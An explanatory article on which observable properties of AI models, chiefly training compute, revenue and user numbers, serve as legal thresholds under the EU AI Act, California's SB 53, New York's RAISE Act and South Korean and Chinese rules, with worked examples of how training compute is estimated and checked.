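# Which observable properties of AI models can serve as regulatory thresholds

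## What makes a property of an AI model usable as a threshold?

Laws on artificial intelligence increasingly regulate general-purpose AI models themselves, as well as the products that people build with them. These models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, can competently do many different tasks. Most pose little danger, but a few might help someone design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Lawmakers want the developers of those few to test them, secure them and report accidents. This work is expensive, so a law has to state which models it covers.

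Risk would be the natural criterion, but it cannot be observed directly in a model. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and both depend on more than the model itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the other factors: how many malicious actors there are and how able they are, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. Testing the model helps, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict risk in real use. Legal and policy definitions do not solve the problem either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that such definitions, where they exist, mostly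 describe what a model produces and seldom what it is capable of.

Regulators cannot measure the risk directly, so they measure another quantity, called a proxy, and set a threshold for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare a quantity with a set value, and give more scrutiny to whatever exceeds that value.

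Under the Dodd-Frank Act, for example, a US bank with $250 billion or more in total assets counts as systemically important, and the Federal Reserve supervises it more closely. Any sharp line is somewhat arbitrary because the risk grows gradually, but crossing this one is at least easy to predict. Risk.net's *Huntington, Fifth Third set to become cat III banks in 2026* reports that two banks planned acquisitions that would put them over the line and into a stricter regulatory category. One of them, Fifth Third, had average assets of $215.2 billion before its purchase.

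A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Training compute is the total computation used to train the model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one calculation on the kind of number computers use for decimals. FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOP/s is a speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. The EU's threshold for its upper tier of models is 10^25 FLOP, which would take that chip more than 50,000 weeks. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images or audio, and a multimodal model handles several.

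In EU law, the provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A downstream developer builds on a model that someone else made. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. People often call such models open source, usually wrongly, since most developers withhold the training data and code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a company can release a closed model's parameters later but cannot take them back once they are public. A threshold that covers an open-weight model only after its release therefore comes too late for any duty that would have kept the parameters private.

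### Four places to take the measurement

*Drawing Lines* (Bommasani, 2023) described the problem early, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. It compared the problem to setting income tax brackets, which treat people differently according to one number and need a price index to stay current. Bommasani argued that a government can base thresholds for AI models on the company, the resources spent on the model, the model itself, or its effect on society. The California report, which he later co-wrote, keeps these four categories and pairs each with a threshold from older regulation.

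Developer-level properties include head count and revenue. For example, US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. The $250 billion threshold for banks is another example. Cost-level properties measure the money, energy, data or computation that went into the model. The parallel in the California report is the Clean Air Act, which requires permits for facilities that could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year, or 250 tons for most kinds of facility. The parallel is loose because emissions are an output of a facility, while compute is an input to a model.

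Model-level properties describe the finished model and include its parameter count, its modality and its score at finding software vulnerabilities. A regulator could set a limit on that score, much as laboratories test children's products against a lead limit of 100 parts per million. Impact-level properties, most obviously the number of commercial users, appear once people start using the model. The EU's Digital Services Act uses this kind of threshold when it singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

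The California report's main rule for choosing a threshold is that it should fit the aim of the law. If legislators want to protect start-ups, they should count employees or revenue. If they fear that a model will help people carry out cyberattacks, they should measure how well it performs at cyberattacks, and if they worry about disruption from mass adoption, they should measure adoption. AI policy has mostly used training compute instead, whatever the aim, because lawmakers could count it. Heim and Koessler, who view compute more favorably, similarly argue that policymakers should settle which risks they want to counter and which models could pose them before picking a metric, and only then choose a value and the duties that go with it.

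### Five tests

Choosing a threshold starts with finding a property that fits the regulation's aim. Bommasani and colleagues propose three tests for the separate question of whether measuring that property will work in practice.

One factor is how early the property can be measured or estimated. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, since it has to budget for it. It can measure test scores only once a model exists, and the number of users only after release. This timing limits which duties a law can usefully attach to the threshold. A rule about handling training data achieves little if the developer learns a year after training that the rule applied. Knowing early helps companies prepare to comply, but it also lets them plan to stay just under the threshold.

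Measurability depends on how hard the number is to obtain and whether people agree on the method. Disagreement over how to count can stall a law.

The last of the three is external verifiability, which means that someone other than the developer can check the property. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI rules in New York, which let the regulated organisations decide for themselves whether they were in scope. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders could not tell whether a firm was exempt from the rules or ignoring them. The literature disagrees about how easily outsiders can verify AI metrics. The California report says that outsiders can reproduce test results but can check training compute only if they can monitor the developer's computers. Heim and Koessler rate compute as easier to verify, because a cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without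 seeing any trade secrets. Both seem right, but about different outsiders. A university laboratory can rerun a test on a released model but cannot see into a data centre, and a cloud company is in the opposite position.

A property can pass all three tests and still be useless as a threshold. For example, the developer knows the number of letters in a model's name before training, everybody counts it the same way, and anyone can check it. But that number has nothing to do with danger, and a company could avoid the rule by picking a shorter name. Two further tests, both from Heim and Koessler, exclude such properties. A property should be related to risk, and it should be hard for developers to circumvent.

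Risk-tracking is how closely the quantity rises and falls with the risk. When they diverge, the law either burdens a harmless model or misses a dangerous one, and measuring the quantity more precisely does not fix this.

Difficulty of circumvention is how hard it is for a developer to keep the number below the threshold without reducing the risk. It depends mostly on what the developer gives up by lowering the number. Using less compute with the same methods produces a worse model, which is a lot to give up to avoid regulation. Parameter count is easier to circumvent, because developers can prune a model, deleting some of its parameters without necessarily making it less capable. Test scores are easier still, because a company could build a model that does badly on the official test but well at the job the test was meant to measure. Bank assets are a good threshold by this standard, because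 banks want to grow and will cross the threshold knowing that stricter rules follow. American Express crossed it, as Risk.net reported in *American Express set to become category III bank*, and became subject to tighter capital and liquidity rules as a result.

Heim and Koessler also favor a metric that tracks the cost of development, so that the regulatory burden falls on companies that can bear it. Placing the burden this way is better understood as a possible aim of a law than as a criterion for judging a metric.

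The five tests conflict with one another, and the sharpest conflict is usually between tracking risk and being easy to measure. In Heim and Koessler's ratings of eleven metrics, parameter count gets "high" for ease of measurement but "low to medium" for correlation with risk, while direct estimates of risk get "high" for correlation but "low" for ease. Training compute falls in between, with "medium" for correlation and "high" for ease. These ratings are their own judgements, which they call preliminary, but the pattern is convincing. Measurements closer to the harm also tend to become available later and to be more disputed.

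### Where the line goes

After choosing a property, regulators must still set the threshold's value. Bommasani advised in 2023 testing any proposed scheme on existing models to see which tier each one falls into. He explained that this is hard because most companies don't disclose their compute, their test results or how people use their models. An invented example avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on companies' data.

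Suppose there are ten models, A to J, in order of training compute. A and B took less than 10^24 FLOP. C, D and E lie between 10^24 and 10^25, F, G and H between 10^25 and 10^26, and I and J above that. Suppose also that C, F, H and J are dangerous and the other six are harmless, which in real life nobody would know. A regulator who considers three possible lines gets these results:

| Line (FLOP) | Models covered | Harmless but covered | Dangerous but missed |
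|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | I, J | I | C, F, H |
| 10^25 | F, G, H, I, J | G, I | C |
| 10^24 | C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J | D, E, G, I | none |

A lower line misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones, so the best line depends on how bad each error is. Suppose missing a dangerous model is *w* times as bad as covering a harmless one. The total weighted error is 1 + 3*w* for the highest line, 2 + *w* for the middle line and 4 for the lowest. The highest line is best if *w* is below one half, the middle line if *w* is between one half and 2, and the lowest if *w* is above 2.

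The size of *w* depends partly on the duties the law imposes. If the law requires only a notification, covering D by mistake wastes an afternoon, so *w* is very large and the threshold should be low. If it requires months of testing and tight security, covering a harmless model by mistake is a real loss, so *w* is smaller and the threshold should be higher. Heim and Koessler, who don't use this arithmetic, also conclude that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. They add that a crude proxy should trigger only light, provisional duties, and that better measurements should determine the rest. Legislators have settled on different values. A model whose training compute falls between the EU's threshold and South Korea's is in the EU's upper tier but outside the Korean class.

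In the example, no compute threshold avoids both kinds of error, because the dangerous model C took less compute than the harmless model I. To avoid both, the regulator would have to measure something other than compute.

ESM3, a model that designs proteins, is a plausible real-world counterpart to C. Its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a tenth of the EU's threshold, and is free to download. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. They describe that judgement as subjective and cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger. Whether the EU's threshold is wrong to exclude ESM3 depends on who is right, and settling that would require the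 risk estimate that the threshold was meant to replace. The Act lets the Commission place a model below the threshold in the upper tier on other grounds, but only if the model counts as general-purpose, and ESM3 may not, because it produces proteins and no human language.

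## Which properties do current laws use?

Most laws on frontier AI start with a model's training compute, and some add its developer's revenue. The EU's AI Act also starts with training compute, but it gives the European Commission a list of other properties to weigh when a model falls below the compute threshold.

### The EU's two tiers

The Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. What qualifies as a model with systemic risk therefore shifts as models advance, but the numerical threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

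Lower-tier duties are mostly paperwork. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document certain information for authorities or downstream developers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers in the upper tier must also test and secure the model, report serious incidents, and address dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

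The Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a working threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

The statute itself sets the compute threshold for the upper tier. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this tier if suitable technical assessments show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The legal criterion is therefore capability, and compute is only evidence of it.

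In theory, a model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP could enter the upper tier on its test results alone, without a Commission decision. But Article 51 specifies no benchmark or score for a provider to compare its results with. Compute is currently the only part of the article that a provider can apply by calculation, though the Commission can add benchmarks and change the compute figure.

### Contesting the presumption

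Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. A company that has budgeted 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a training run already knows that the model will meet the condition, so the two weeks can start before the model exists.

With its notification, the provider may argue that its model should stay out of the upper tier. It has to demonstrate that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments as insufficient, the model counts as one with systemic risk.

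It is hard to prove that a model poses little risk when nobody can measure its risk directly. The right to contest probably helps most when a model took a lot of compute to train but can do only a limited range of things, since the provider can cite those limits as evidence. The provider of an ordinary large chatbot would have a much weaker case.

If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified it about, it may designate the model itself.

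### Designation and the Annex XIII list

The Commission may also designate a model that never reached 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. In either case it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, whose text Prighter's *Annex XIII* and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduce:

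- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, which can be counted in tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes);
- (c) training compute, in FLOP or as estimated from a mix of cost, time and energy use;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, together with the state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality, and special types of data such as biological sequences;
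- (e) results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the law presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

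Only criterion (f) includes a number, and reaching it has much less legal effect than reaching 10^25 FLOP. A model with 12,000 business users is presumed to have a high impact on the market, but this does not put it in the upper tier without a Commission decision.

The annex doesn't rank or weight the criteria, and Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, calls for an overall assessment. But the European Commission says in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive by itself. A modest model could therefore enter the upper tier because it works well as an agent, carrying out long tasks with outside software. Providers can read all seven criteria and still not know whether the Commission will designate their model.

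Annex XIII covers three of the four places where Bommasani suggested measuring. It leaves out the company, so its criteria would not distinguish a start-up from a large company with an identical model.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment starting six months after the decision, if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

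Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to trade secret protection. The Commission's press release on the start of enforcement in August 2026 describes the upper tier but doesn't name any models or link to a list. This is only weak evidence that the Commission had designated no models, since a press release could easily leave them out. The scientific panel is active and met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

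### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

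The European Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine. It has issued procedural rules for such cases that let it investigate and request measures before it formally opens proceedings. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reported that incidents at AI laboratories were the first test of the Commission's new powers.

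Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that providers' own criteria still partly shape what counts as compliance, as safety and even as "frontier". That weakens the enforcement powers. The criticism is fair for the duties, which leave providers much room to decide when they have tested enough. It applies less to which models the duties cover, because the statute sets the 10^25 threshold and providers cannot redefine it, although they count their own training compute.

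The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July, mainly to delay and simplify its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It did not change how the Act classifies models, since it leaves Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII unamended. The Commission can still change both the compute threshold and the annex, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

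Two of the changes involve the number of users and company size, properties that the classification of models ignores or treats as secondary. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Digital Services Act identifies those services by their monthly users, so the number of users now helps determine which authority supervises an AI product. The European Union also extended several concessions from small firms to "small mid-caps", the next size up, including simpler documentation for high-risk systems and a lower ceiling on some fines. A company's small size reduces its burden under EU law but doesn't take its model out of the upper tier.

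### The United States

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. For models trained with more than 10^26 operations, it required companies to tell the federal government their training plans, how they protected the parameters from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3, the protein-design model, was trained with about ten times that many operations, so the order covered a kind of model that the EU's threshold misses.

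The order also used parameter count and the speed of computing clusters. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" included having at least tens of billions of parameters, alongside generality and dangerous capabilities. It also required reports on large computing clusters, which it defined partly by a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs take longer because chips don't sustain their theoretical maximum speed.

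President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California uses the same threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

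Stricter duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish the transparency report but not the framework. Neither document is required of a company with $100 billion in revenue if training its biggest model took 9 × 10^25 operations.

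This is close to what the California report recommended. The compute threshold identifies models that might be dangerous, and the revenue threshold identifies companies that can afford to meet the stricter duties. The weakness is that a small company's model may be just as dangerous as a large one's. Counting affiliates' revenue at least stops a large group from avoiding the stricter duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

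New York's legislature first chose a different second property, the cost of compute. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. This threshold was much lower because distillation can pass on much of a strong model's ability with a fraction of the computation.

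As computing gets cheaper, a model needs more of it to reach a threshold set in dollars. The New York bill's two main conditions, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, coincide when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. If that price halves, a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million, and the law no longer covers models between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 operations, even though they are no safer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments of March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test of $500 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

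As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a threshold of its own. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all regulate frontier AI, but none had become law.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of a high-performance AI system. Its implementing decree limits this duty to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute and also meet criteria on how advanced and how risky they are. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

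The same decree uses revenue and user numbers to decide which foreign AI companies must appoint a representative in South Korea. A company must do so if it has annual revenue above 1 trillion won, AI-service revenue above 10 billion won, or an average of at least one million Korean users a day. These thresholds identify companies that do enough business in the country for the government to want a local contact, and they have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

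China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, have no compute threshold. Providers must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if their service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which requires a judgement about its effects. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed requiring a security assessment for chatbots that imitate human companions once they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Both sets of rules cover services offered to the public, so they take effect much later in a model's life than a compute threshold can.

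### The thresholds side by side

| Law | Property | Value | Duty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | Generality; the guidelines use compute and modality | 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, upper tier by presumption | Training compute | Over 10^25 FLOP | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Enforceable since August 2026 |
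| EU AI Act, upper tier by designation | The seven criteria of Annex XIII | None that decides the outcome | The upper-tier duties, after a Commission decision | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute | Over 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53, all frontier developers | Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports | In force |
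| California SB 53, large developers | Training compute and revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million | Also a public safety framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Training compute and its cost | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, incident reports | Replaced by the 2026 amendments |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Training compute and revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
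| South Korea, safety duties | Training compute, plus criteria on technology and risk | 10^26 FLOP | Risk management over the system's life | In force; no fines yet |
| South Korea, foreign companies | Revenue or daily users | 1 trillion won, 10 billion won from AI services, or 1 million users | Local representative | In force; no fines yet |

Training compute is the only property in the table that can bring a model under safety duties without another condition or an official's decision. It does so in California and the EU, though in the EU the provider has a right to contest it. In California and New York, revenue determines how much a developer must do, but only after a model has passed 10^26 operations. The number of users triggers administrative duties in South Korea and helps allocate supervision in the EU.

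Most of the other properties matter only when the Commission considers whether to designate a model. Annex XIII lists parameter count, the size and quality of the data, modality, test results and the number of end-users, but it sets no value for any of them that triggers a legal obligation. The American order included a parameter count in a legal definition, which lapsed with the order.

None of these laws uses a capability test score as a threshold, even though the EU's legal criterion is capability. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore starts out in the EU's upper tier even if its test results are poor, while one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP will probably stay outside it, even with excellent results, unless the Commission intervenes. California's law classes neither as a frontier model. The laws also don't count inference compute (the computation a model uses each time it answers)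 or downloads of open-weight models.

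## How is training compute measured, and can anyone check it?

Developers calculate a model's training compute rather than measure it directly, using either the model's design or the chips that trained it. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, explains both methods. The Commission describes the same methods in its July 2025 guidelines, but its rules on what to count differ from the study's, which can put a model in another tier.

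### Counting from the model

A language model learns from text split into tokens. For each token it first makes a prediction, in what engineers call a forward pass. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass costs about 2 operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass costs about twice as much, or 4 operations per parameter. Together they cost 6 operations per parameter for every token:

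training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with one billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^23 FLOP. That is just over the EU's working threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models, which was still current in July 2026 according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would be just under the threshold.

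The formula leaves out the computation that modern language models use to compare each token with the others in the text, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, Erben and colleagues found that the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. Most of Llama's training text came in pieces of about 8,000 tokens, but the detailed calculation would be necessary for a model trained mainly on pieces of more than 100,000 tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used.

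### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method doesn't require any knowledge of the model's design. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run, and the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieved, which engineers call utilisation:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40 percent utilisation. The European Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for this chip. Multiplying these figures gives about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly three times the threshold for the EU's upper tier, which the run would cross on its thirtieth day.

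Utilisation is usually the hardest of the four numbers for an outsider to find. It is typically between 20 and 60 percent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. An outsider who knew the other three numbers for this run could only say that it took between 1.5 and 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be enough to place the model in the upper tier. If the run had lasted 30 days, the range would be 0.5 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the outsider couldn't tell which tier the model belonged to.

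The peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed, so a developer has to use the peak speed for the format it trained in. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. In the study, models trained with the same number of operations performed almost equally well in 32-bit and 16-bit formats, which supports this choice.

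### How far the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the gap was at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

One reason for the gap is that chips do work the parameter formula leaves out. For example, developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count by a third, from 6 operations per parameter to 8, for the same model and data. The Commission lets providers exclude this repeated work. That is difficult to do from hardware records, which show how busy a chip was but not which task it was running. The study therefore advised against excluding particular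 techniques from the count.

A gap of this size does not affect the classification of a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be in the EU's upper tier on either estimate. Suppose, however, that the parameter method puts a model at 8 × 10^24 and the hardware method puts it at 1.12 × 10^25. Under the study's proposal, the developer would have to report both figures, and the estimate used would be their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is 9.5 × 10^24. The European Commission requires only one estimate, by any method, as long as the provider believes it is accurate to within 30 percent and documents its assumptions. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25. This means that a model reported at between about 7.7 × 10^24 and the EU's threshold of 10^25 can exceed the threshold without anyone having broken the reporting rules.

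### What counts as training

Both formulas work for any stage of a model's development, so the law has to specify which stages to add up. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the compute used for all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

Under the approach that Erben and colleagues call inclusion by default, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Developers would not have to track small items in detail if these came to less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asked.

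Despite its name, this rule is narrower than the one the European Commission adopted, which generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's own attempts | Counts | Counts under the general rule |
| Generating private synthetic data | Doesn't count if the data is reusable | Counts, including discarded samples |
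| Generating public synthetic data | Doesn't count if the data is reusable | Doesn't count |
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Don't count | Don't count if they only taught the developers something |
| Building a model from several existing ones | Largest one counts in some cases, the sum in others | All the compute behind the combined parameters counts |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

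The Commission uses this broad count only for the upper tier. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only the compute that directly updates parameters, so one model can have two official figures.

Pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large general dataset, usually takes most of the compute. Fine-tuning on example answers takes much less, and the study estimates that it added about 1 percent for Llama 3.1 405B.

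Reinforcement learning can use much more compute. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on the stages after pre-training. The attempts can take far more computation than the learning. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning step would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation. The study's rule counts the search too, because the positions it produced depended on how well the program played at the time.

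The two rules diverge most on synthetic data. For example, a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by the parameter formula. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic. The developer generated them with a 400-billion-parameter model, kept one sample in ten and did not publish the data. It therefore generated 10 trillion tokens, which took 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP, because generation needs only forward passes. The study's rule excludes this compute, so the total stays at 8.4 × 10^24, below the EU's upper threshold. The Commission's rule includes it, which raises the total to 1.64 × 10^25 and puts the model in the upper tier.

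The model exceeds the threshold only because of the discarded samples. If the developer had generated only the samples it kept, the total would have been 9.2 × 10^24. Publishing the dataset would also bring the model under the threshold, because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate public data.

The study excludes reusable data because one dataset can train many models, and because it is hard to tell which model wrote a text. A developer that buys synthetic data may not know how many samples the seller threw away. Even so, the Commission's rule fits the Act better, since the recital names synthetic data generation, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge.

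A merged model's tier can also depend on how its compute is counted. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that a developer combines into one larger model. They recommend counting only the largest of the ten, arguing that combining models mostly reuses abilities they already have. That gives 10^25 FLOP, which doesn't exceed the EU's threshold, whereas the Commission's rule would add the ten up to 10^26 if they were trained separately. Erben and colleagues admit that their rule would let a developer hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, though they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so. For models that share a common base and then specialise on different data before merging, they would count the base once and add the specialised training.

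In distillation, a smaller student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher. Neither rule counts the teacher's training, so a student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP can stay below the EU's threshold even if its teacher took 10^26. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of a teacher's training contributed to the student's abilities. The study does count the operations used to produce the teacher's outputs if those outputs are specific to the student's training, and the Commission counts them if the outputs form a private dataset. Producing the outputs can take more compute than training the student. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, running it takes 20 operations per token for each of the student's parameters, while training the student takes 6.

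### When the provider must notify

Erben and colleagues studied when a developer can know that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, because that knowledge starts the two-week notification period. Three to twelve months before training, the developer knows roughly how many chips it will have. Small-scale experiments two to six weeks before the start make its compute estimate more reliable, and in the last two weeks it fixes the configuration and commits the chips. They recommend notification at that final point, when the estimate is good but the developer hasn't yet used most of the compute.

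The European Commission likewise expects providers to estimate training compute before the main pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, their notification has to give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how they arrived at it. The study also recommended further submissions after training and once the model is final, because a regulator can't test a model before it has been trained. The Commission's notification rules don't include these later submissions.

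A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting training compute for as long as it develops the model, because the Commission treats later versions from the same provider as the same model. A model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train would exceed the threshold if its developer later used another 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. Different rules apply when another company modifies the model.

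Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases to the public.

### Checking a declared figure

Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers to report their own compute. None had an independent technical way to confirm a figure or to establish that a developer had declared all its relevant runs.

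Ansari wrote this in April 2026, four months before the Commission could enforce the rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. Such requests can produce more detailed records, but the records still come from the developer, and evaluating the model gives only indirect evidence of its training compute. Ansari's criticism therefore still largely applies. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which might let officials see the training records first-hand.

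The easiest check is to compare the two methods. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a developer that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24 would go undetected. The check is weakest just above the threshold, where a small understatement benefits a developer most.

The two methods can also agree without confirming each other. Developers often calculate utilisation by dividing the tokens they processed per second by the number the chips could have processed at full speed. That maximum depends on the number of operations per token. If a developer takes the operations per token from the parameter formula and puts the resulting utilisation into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their speed cancel out. The hardware formula then reduces to the parameter formula,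 6 × parameters × tokens, so the two results match even if the token count is false. A useful comparison needs a separate measurement of utilisation, for example from activity logs on the chips.

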